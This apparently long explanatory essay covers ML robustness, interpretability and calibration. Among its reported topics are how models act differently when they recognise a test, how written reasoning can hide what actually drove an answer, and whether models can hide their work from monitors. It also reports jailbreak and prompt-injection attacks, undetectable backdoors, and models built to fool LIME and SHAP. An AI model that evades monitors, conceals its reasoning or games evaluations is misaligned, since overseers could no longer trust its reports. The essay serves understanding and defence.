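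A backdoor is harder to rule out than an ordinary adversarial example. It is a trigger that someone plants through the training data, such as a small symbol that makes a network misread any sign carrying it. To show that a network has none, a verifier has to consider every possible trigger and, for each one, every image it might appear on. Wurm proves that this check belongs to a harder class of problem than ruling out adversarial examples, at least for triggers made from a fixed set of values. He also cites a result by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can be planted so that no efficient test will find it.

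Verifiers can also prove only properties that someone has specified formally, and making them faster would not change this. An engineer can write "every value within 8/255" as a formula, but nobody can do the same for every image that a driver would recognise as a stop sign, or for every way of wording an instruction in an email.

### Testing against old attacks

Most defences come with no proof that they work, so people have to test them. Researchers often test a new defence on attacks that worked on earlier systems. These tests tend to overstate how well the defence works, much as testing a network on held-out X-rays from its own hospital can overstate how well it will work elsewhere. The attacks were devised before the defence existed, and an attacker who has studied the defence will try something else.

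A defence can also stop an attack's search without removing the weakness. Suppose an engineer rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the slopes are zero and can't guide an iterated attack. The network appears robust in the test, though the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the slopes, or design the image on another network and transfer it. Attacks like these, designed with knowledge of the defence, are called adaptive attacks. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on 12 language-model defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time (*The Attacker Moves Second*).

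Developers can train a model against an attacker that adapts. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains one language model to write jailbreaks while another learns to resist them. On a Qwen model, this cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that writes readable prompts, from 45.0% to 7.2%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens that need not make sense, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The gain was larger against PAIR, as expected, because the defence focused mainly on readable prompts. An earlier defence did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%. Both attacks adjust their prompts to the target model, but they are general methods, and an attack built for this defence might do better.

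*GPT-Red* (2026) applies similar training to prompt injection on a larger scale. The defending models became steadily more robust on tests the researchers had kept out of training. However, some of the attacking models settled on a narrow class of strategies. This weakens the method because a defender learns little about attacks it never faces in training.

### The claim that no guardrails can be complete

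Apostol Vassilev of NIST, who led the institute's terminology report on adversarial machine learning, argues that a complete defence is impossible. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. In a June 2026 press release, NIST presented the result as a proof that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails, the filters, rules and training meant to keep a model within its operator's policy.

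The proof treats guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. It first assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. The number of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because anyone can make a new one by adding harmless text to an existing one.

1. Choose a number $n$ and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits".
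2. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. A simple program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and output the first prompt that passed.
4. That program consists of some fixed code plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down, or 20 bits when $n$ is a million. For large $n$, the program is shorter than $n$ bits and still outputs $x$, which contradicts the statement it has just verified.

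The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even when it is true. Another theorem extends this result to models with a maximum prompt length, which all real models have.

This argument proves less than the press release claims. It shows that the checker cannot verify a fact about the length of programs, but a filter can block a harmful prompt without knowing anything about the programs that might output it. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, so a valid impossibility result must require that the model stay useful, and the theorem doesn't. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and an enormous table could in principle hold the right verdict for each. Vassilev points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test them all, which is a good practical objection but doesn't make such a table logically impossible.

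The practical conclusion may well be right anyway. Vassilev also argues from the ambiguity of language. His example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", could be a request for history, for academic cryptography or for help with a crime, and a filter that is given only the sentence cannot determine which. This ambiguity and the number of defences that have already failed support the conclusion better than the theorem does.

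The proof shows that such prompts must exist, but not how to find them. According to NIST, defenders can still hire red teams, people who attack a system to improve it, to look for new attacks before criminals do. They can also keep updating the guardrails with what the red teams find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's goal is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

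### Superhuman Go programs

Research on the board game Go suggests how hard that goal is to reach, and tests the hope that systems will become robust simply by becoming more capable. Go should be an easy case. The best programs play far better than any person, they train against opponents that are trying to win, and attackers can make only legal moves. Unlike image recognition, Go also has no built-in conflict between playing well normally and playing well under attack.

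Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect from capture. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

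The researchers had begun with a cruder attack that tricked KataGo into passing too early. They blocked it with a fixed rule, trained a new adversary against the patched program, and found the ring attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first, already used by KataGo's developer, was to start some training games from positions with ring attacks. The second was to run nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo against it. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case small local filters made large rings hard to follow. They then trained new adversaries against the resulting programs.

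| Defence | Search | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one new adversary, and all but one of the adversaries in the table used another version of the ring. The one in the top row got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The transformer also lost, which suggests that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program trained only against copies of itself may never encounter the shapes that would expose its mistake.

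The defences made attacks harder. The drop from 81% to 4% shows that extra search can defeat an adversary that easily beats a faster opponent, and *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, reports that new attacks took more computing than attacks on the undefended program. Once an attack was known, defending against it took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training KataGo to resist them. But a defender has to do this for every attack, because an attacker needs only one that still works. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, which is far from Vassilev's goal.

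The Go example shows that capability alone does not bring robustness, though it may help. Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger image models withstood altered photographs better, but in research they cite, larger language models were not reliably harder to fool. In that research, extra computing helped attackers more than defenders when model size was fixed, although larger models benefited more from defensive training. Newer language models also tend to resist prompt injection better than older ones, but their developers have been training them to do so, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to capability.

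### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Even if some attacks will always succeed, an organisation can limit the damage they do. Making an AI office assistant ten times as robust would only force an attacker to send it about ten times as many emails. Requiring approval for payments over £50 would cap the loss from any single unapproved payment, however persuasive the email.

Such a limit has to be in the ordinary program around the model, not in the model's instructions. That program carries out the agent's tool requests, so it can also block them. If it blocks mail to unknown addresses, no wording in an email can change that, because the program does not follow instructions in emails. This restores some of the separation between commands and data that databases have and language models lack.

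It is usually safest to grant an agent permissions for one task at a time. An assistant summarising an inbox needs to read messages but not to pay invoices. The program can also withdraw permissions during the task. For example, it might block an agent that has read a stranger's web page from sending anything out until the user approves. An injected instruction to leak a private file would then fail even if the agent obeyed it. The program can also replace actions that are hard to undo with ones that are much quicker to reverse, such as saving a draft instead of sending it, or moving files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them.

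All of this makes agents less useful. An agent that installs software needs broad permissions, and a user who has to approve every step may soon approve without reading. Some harmful actions also look exactly like the agent's job. In the Gray Swan contest, hiding the contract deadline required only abilities that a useful inbox assistant must have.

Physical systems are harder to restrict, because a car that misreads a stop sign still needs control of its brakes and accelerator. Engineers can limit a robot arm's speed and force near people. That would make a mistaken shove much less dangerous but would do little to make an arm holding a knife safer, so someone also has to decide which objects the arm may pick up.

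## Why is it hard to check a network by looking inside it?

Engineers could restrict a system more sensibly if they knew which mistakes it was likely to make. Tests reveal mistakes only on the inputs somebody thought to try. Examining the network itself might reveal others, such as those caused by relying on the markers in X-rays. But it is hard to turn the network's computations into an explanation people can use, and to check whether that explanation is right.

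### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep algorithms secret, most people lack the training to read them, and machine learning produces calculations that don't match the way people reason, partly because of their scale. Publishing a network removes the secrecy, and outside experts can examine it for people who lack the training, but those experts still face the mismatch between its calculations and human reasoning.

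COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is opaque at least partly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018) reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that three short rules that use only a person's age and number of past crimes predict re-arrest just as accurately. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was also simple, and a hospital that had its weights could have seen how much each measurement counted.

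Nobody can read a deep network in that way. If an engineer multiplies everything that feeds into a ReLU (one of the on-off units that make verification slow) by ten and divides every weight leading out of it by ten, the network gives exactly the same answers to every image. An engineer can therefore learn little about a weight's importance from its size. A weight's effect also depends on whether its unit is on for a given image, which depends on all the weights in earlier layers. Reading one of ResNet50's weights every second would take about 296 days, and the engineer still wouldn't know whether the network had learned to look at lungs or at markers.

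### Gradient maps

Most tools for explaining a network leave the weights alone and ask which parts of an input mattered to one particular answer. A gradient map does this for images. For each pixel, the computer works out how steeply the score $S$ for the chosen label would change if that pixel changed slightly:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

It then draws the steep pixels brightly. Attackers use nearly the same calculation to decide which pixels to alter.

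Slopes describe only very small changes, which can make important evidence look unimportant. If the map uses the network's probability $p$ instead of the raw score, and $p$ comes from a logistic curve, the slope for every pixel contains the factor $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. A shadow on the lung that makes the network almost certain of pneumonia can look 250 times less important than the same shadow in a doubtful case. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, avoids this problem by adding up the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one.

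Even an accurate map shows which parts of an image the network used, but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a Siberian husky gives essentially the same map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Researchers often print only the map for the correct label, so a reader who sees the dog's face highlighted will naturally assume that the network recognised a dog.

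### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here they divide a network's output among the features of the input. Suppose an X-ray may contain a metal marker (A) and a shadow on the lung (B), and two networks give these probabilities of pneumonia:

| Features present | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
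| A only | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

We can explain Network 1's output of 0.9 by adding the features one at a time, in both possible orders. Adding A first raises the output from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.4, and adding it second raises the output from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. A's credit is the average of these gains, 0.5. Adding B raises the output by 0.1 when it comes first and by 0.3 when it comes second, so B's credit is 0.2. The two credits add up to 0.7, the difference between the output of 0.9 and the starting value of 0.2.

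Network 2 gets the same credits. A gains 0.7 or 0.3 and B gains 0.4 or nothing, so the averages are again 0.5 and 0.2. But without the shadow, Network 1's output would fall from 0.9 to 0.6, while Network 2's would stay at 0.9 with the marker alone. A doctor therefore can't tell from the credits whether the shadow affected this patient's result.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers every method whose credits add up to the change in output and which treats features separately when the model does, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. For networks of ordinary complexity, these methods may be no better than random guessing for telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature matters at all near the input being explained. They cite a clinical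 trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the results. This inference is invalid because a feature that raises the output in one combination and lowers it in another can get zero credit.

The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also checked credits for the kinds of networks people actually train, using eight standard datasets, and found failures there too. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. DeGrave and colleagues did something like this when they swapped the markers between two X-rays and watched the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 change. This works well, but it is a form of testing, and someone has to suspect the marker first.

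Exact Shapley values also take too long to compute for most inputs. With 20 features, the network must be run on about a million combinations, and the number doubles with each extra feature. SHAP, the usual software, therefore runs only a sample of them. When a combination leaves out a feature, SHAP still has to give the network a value for it, and usually takes one from another case. Many of the resulting inputs are unlike anything the network will receive in use.

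### Testing the explanations

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrawing the map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that shows what the trained network learned about a bird should change completely.

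Plain gradient maps did change when layers were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values lost all relation to those in the original map almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the map.

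In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. It learned over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without learning anything. Some methods also multiply the slope by the pixel's value, which gives zero wherever the background is black, so the digit's shape appears in the map whatever the network has learned.

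Later work makes the verdict on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and the network was trained to name only one of them, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a network built to show how much each patch of an image contributes, and its maps change when the weights are randomised. However, passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still mislead.

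Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a false cue to someone who doesn't know what to look for, which is the task that matters most for brittleness. They trained networks to rely on false cues planted in the images. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also pointed to a false cue when the network did not use it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It compares networks that do and don't rely on false cues, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown ones. A hospital usually has only the network it bought, so it couldn't make that comparison.

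People can also design a model so that explanation tools hide how it makes decisions. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built programs to judge defendants by race alone, using records of 6,172 people from the COMPAS data. They then used two popular tools to identify which features mattered. LIME, which alters an input at random many times and fits a simple formula to the results, ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set. SHAP did so for 84% of them. The programs built to fool LIME made the same decisions as a rule that openly used only race, and those built to fool SHAP agreed with that rule in 91% of cases.

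This is possible because both tools test a program on artificial records, many of which look unlike any real defendant's, so the explanation partly describes how the program treats people who don't exist. A dishonest maker can exploit this. It should also worry honest makers, because training does little to determine how a network behaves on combinations that never occur. *SHLIME*, a 2025 paper whose subtitle refers to foiling such attacks, suggests that researchers were still working on the problem six years later.

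### Features and circuits

Other researchers try to work out what a network represents internally and how it uses those representations. They start from a layer's activations, the numbers it passes on for a given input. If networks store overlapping features, as the idea of superposition suggests, a single activation will rarely stand for one thing. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations $h$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a very long list:

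$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate rewriting, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Researchers call each direction a feature. They guess its meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly, then check the guess by strengthening or weakening the feature and observing how the output changes. A circuit is a set of features that activate one another as the network produces an answer.

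Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used a related method in 2025 to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. *J-Space* (2026) describes that work as tracing hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of poems. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers replaced them with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a coloured map because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answer changed as they had predicted.

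The method covers only part of what the model does. The researchers said it gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also studied a stand-in built from readable features, and its output matched the model's only about half the time.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for something narrower: words that a model is ready to use but may never write. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ would carry through to the last layer, averaged over a thousand passages of text:

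$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Multiplying the current activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's last step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out what the activations tend to make the model write in general, not just in this text.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In another, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it, and when the researchers replaced that representation with the one for "Rugby", the model wrote "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the words the lens shows to the thoughts a person is aware of, but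 takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

The lens is useful in safety work. It showed that one model had identified planted text in search results as a prompt injection. In safety tests it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed these, the model could behave maliciously in ways it had not during the original test. A model may therefore behave well in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

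These readable representations account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, but they largely control what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of each concept into a readable part, typically 6% or 7% of the total, and the rest. They scaled both to the same strength and used each to swap one concept for another. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

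The concepts that appear in the lens don't control everything the model does. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage set in the past, the model kept to the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when they asked when the events took place. A shortcut could also drive an answer without appearing in the lens, so an auditor who sees nothing suspicious there can't rule one out. The lens also misses concepts that don't fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

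Two other results from 2025 are reasons to be less confident in features generally. A team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations did better than one that used sparse autoencoder features, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team then gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and found features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained models. Guided backpropagation has the same problem. A feature that seems meaningful to a person may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned, so the main evidence has to come from experiments in which researchers change a feature and predict the result.

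### Written reasoning

Unlike image networks, many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is not a reliable explanation of the answer, because it is also output, and a model can write a plausible argument that leaves out whatever decided the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct choice was always (A). The models then picked (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

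In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length mention in their written reasoning what influenced their answers. They added a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion that a particular answer was right, and looked at the cases where the model switched to that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the real influence. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may be different for current ones.

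Models can also describe their own methods wrongly. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two paths, one that estimated the total and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can calculate $3^2 - 2$ without writing anything down, but for a long calculation it needs to write out intermediate results. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor when the task required written steps. The reasoning can therefore reveal a good deal to a monitor on hard tasks, but much less about quick judgements, such as whether to trust a sentence in an email.

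### Readable models or validated ones

Rudin concludes from the failures of explanation that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, a user who doesn't know which ones can't rely on it for any case.

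She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for data such as ages, test results and criminal records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%. What improved accuracy was being able to see what the models were doing, because that led the team to errors in the data. Simple models have practical advantages too. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error on a form is

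$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%.$$

A judge may also not realise that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which would be obvious if COMPAS were a short list of rules.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a hospital needs evidence that a network is accurate in the exact task it will perform, even if doctors can't understand how it works. *"Just" accuracy?* quotes him as saying that decisions that are "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know why lithium steadies mood, but they had good evidence that both drugs worked. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting a plausible theory. They removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer until clinical trials showed that removing the extra tissue didn't help.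 On this view, if a hospital chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it, some patients will miss a correct diagnosis.

One well-known case supports both Rudin and London. A neural network trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. These patients did have a lower death rate in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. Researchers found the pattern in a readable model and chose that kind of model so that they could correct it, as Rudin would recommend. London answers that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that it would be a mistake to use it for the different decision of who needs intensive care.

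That answer holds only if asthma patients keep getting the usual care. If a hospital used the predictions to send them home, they would no longer get the treatment that made the predictions true. The network would have passed a properly conducted validation and then become dangerous because people acted on its predictions. Validation at the old hospital, under its old policies, could not have revealed this, but a doctor who read the rule would probably have seen it at once.

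The comparison with drugs is weaker here than it appears, because a tablet of aspirin is the same next year and human bodies change slowly, whereas hospitals often replace scanners and revise treatments. All of the eye-disease networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained would have passed a trial on familiar cameras, including those that did worse on a new camera. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* makes a related point about radiography machines. Only specialists may operate them, and users must have some knowledge of how they work because they have to control the ways the machines can fail.

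London's position is strongest for a narrow task under stable conditions, where doctors soon learn whether each prediction was right and the hospital repeats the validation after any important change. It is weaker where errors stay hidden for years. A trial among ordinary patients also doesn't test a system against attackers. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. This seems reasonable, since a doctor who makes the final decision may notice some changes that the network was never tested on.

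*"Just" accuracy?* argues that when a system helps decide who gets scarce treatment, fairness requires reasons that a patient can examine and dispute, however accurate the system is. A patient who is refused a transplant has a stronger claim to such reasons than one whose scan a network has marked as urgent.

When a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, Rudin's case for choosing it is hard to rebut. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that accuracy and built-in explainability need not conflict, though deep networks often outperform simpler models. But a readable model isn't necessarily robust, as Epic's first sepsis model showed.

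Readable models that perform as well as opaque ones are much rarer for photographs and free text. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that approximate explanations can still give users a working understanding of an opaque system. These explanations may suggest things to test, such as a marker that appears bright on a map of an X-ray. But they are poor evidence that a network is safe under new conditions that validation has not covered, where an explanation would be most valuable.

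Neither position fits language-model agents well, because nobody has a readable model that can manage an inbox, and users keep giving agents tasks they haven't been validated on.

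## Does a system give warning before it fails?

People could use a neural network fairly safely without understanding its inner workings if it reliably signalled when it was likely to be wrong. Doctors could check the doubtful X-rays themselves, and an office worker could take over the emails her AI assistant was likely to mishandle. The usual signal is a confidence score, a number given with each answer that is meant to show how likely the answer is to be right.

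### Where the score comes from

An image network's confidence score is usually the probability it assigns to its chosen label. It reflects how strongly the evidence favours that label over the others, not how closely the image resembles the training data. Suppose a model adds up weighted features of an X-ray and converts the total into a probability of pneumonia with a logistic curve. A total of 2 gives 88%. If a faulty scanner makes every feature five times as strong, the total becomes 10 and the probability 99.995%, although the training data contained nothing like that image. Confidence can therefore rise as inputs become less like the training data, which is partly why networks give near-certain labels to fooling images.

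A language model can state its confidence when asked. But that statement is more generated text, like Claude's wrong account of how it added 36 and 59, and it may have little to do with the process that produced the answer. Developers can also check the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, but these mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that could equally well write "sofa" or "couch" gives each about 50%, even if it has identified the furniture correctly. A model may also give a high probability to every word of a false claim that is common in its training text.

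### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose three hypothetical models each answer 1,000 questions and get 750 right. The first gives every answer 90% confidence, so it is overconfident by 15 points. The second gives every answer 75%, so its calibration is perfect, but its scores don't help a user with time to check 250 answers choose which ones to check. The third gives 95% to all its right answers and 30% to all its wrong ones. Its percentages are slightly off, but its discrimination is perfect, so a user could find every mistake.

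To measure calibration, researchers group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence $\bar{c}_b$ with its accuracy $\bar{y}_b$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, \lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in the group and $N$ is the total number of answers. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This is the AUC again, with right and wrong answers in place of sick and healthy patients. The Brier score combines the two properties by averaging the squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

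| Confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 75% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 95% if right, 30% if wrong | 0.11 | 1 | 0.02 |

Calibration matters most when a fixed level of confidence triggers an action. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine a software team that lets an agent block any code change when it is more than 85% confident that the change has a bug. If warnings made with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, the agent will hold up dozens of sound changes. A team that instead reviewed the least confident half of the warnings would need good discrimination but wouldn't need the percentages to be accurate.

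### Confidence under new conditions

A network that is well calibrated in a test may not stay that way, as D'Amour and colleagues found when they tried their eye-disease networks on a new camera. The X-ray example shows how this happens. The network is 99% confident when the marker and the lungs agree and 68% confident when they disagree, and they disagree on 14% of X-rays at the first hospital.

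At the new hospital the marker doesn't help predict the diagnosis, so the clues agree only half the time. The network's average confidence there is 84%, but its accuracy is 50%. Its discrimination is 0.90 at both hospitals. If doctors at the new hospital reviewed every X-ray on which the network was less than 90% confident, they would review half of them, and the network would be correct on about 90% of the rest. Engineers could also notice, before any diagnoses were confirmed, that the share of low-confidence answers had risen from 14% to 50%.

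A network that had learned to use only the marker would give no such warning. It would be 95% confident about every X-ray at both hospitals, but wrong half the time at the new one. How much warning a system gives therefore depends on what it has learned, and a network that relies on a single shortcut uses no other feature that could lower its confidence when the shortcut fails.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

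A separate detector can examine the input instead of the answer. One common kind compares the network's activations for a new image with those for the training images, and gives a warning if they are far apart. Another runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Either kind of detector needs a threshold, and false alarms are hard to avoid when problems are rare. Suppose 1% of a hospital's X-rays come from an unfamiliar scanner, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 X-rays, it flags 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct.

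A network may also get an unfamiliar input right. One that learned about cats from black and white photographs may do well on colour ones, and a detector that blocked them would make the network less useful. It is more dangerous for a detector to miss inputs that the network gets wrong. X-rays from the new hospital might look exactly like the old ones, markers included, and a detector would then have nothing to flag, because only the link between marker and diagnosis has changed.

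Detectors also share weaknesses with the networks they monitor. If a network has learned to ignore part of an image, its activations may hardly change when something odd appears there. Networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve networks, which usually did so under attack. An attacker who knows about the detector can also search for an input that fools both the network and the detector.

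### Declining to answer

A system that can tell when it is likely to be wrong can abstain, either by giving no answer or by passing the case to a person. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 700 answers, of which 630 are right, and 40% confidence to 300 answers, of which 120 are right. It is perfectly calibrated and 75% accurate overall. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it answers 70% of the questions and gets 90% of those right. A model that gives 75% confidence to every answer gains nothing by abstaining, because the answers it withholds are likely to be as accurate as the rest.

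Even here, abstention withholds 120 right answers and still lets through 70 wrong ones given with 90% confidence. No threshold can remove those 70 without also removing the 630 right answers given at the same confidence.

Some tests also discourage abstention. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and no answer earn nothing, a model gets the best score by always guessing. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

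$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}.$$

With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so it should be higher for a diagnosis than for a film recommendation.

Stopping can itself cause harm when the system is an agent or a vehicle, so abstaining works best before the first action that is hard to undo. For example, an airline's agent that stops after cancelling a flight but before booking the new one leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started.

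### The Princeton study of agents

As part of a broader study of reliability, Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents detect their own failures. They used twelve metrics: four for consistency, three for robustness, three for predictability (calibration, discrimination and the Brier score) and two for safety, which they define as following rules and limiting harm when a rule is broken. They did not test deliberate attacks.

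The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining the results. In τ-bench, the agent works for a simulated airline and has to change bookings and issue refunds according to its policies. The researchers used 26 of the τ-bench tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, caused faults in the tools and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

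They chose this measure of confidence because most customers can't access a model's internal numbers. Developers might get better warnings from those numbers or from a second model trained to predict failures. The agent also gives its rating after doing the work, so it may have already sent a refund by the time it reports low confidence in that decision.

To measure consistency of outcome, the researchers take the share of runs $p$ in which the agent succeeds at a task and calculate

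$$(2p - 1)^2.$$

The score is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if the runs split evenly. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time scores $0.8^2 = 0.64$, and so does a task that it solves 10% of the time, because the formula measures repeatability, not success. At a 90% success rate, the chance that eight independent runs all succeed is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. If eight customers made the same request, at least one would get the wrong result more often than not.

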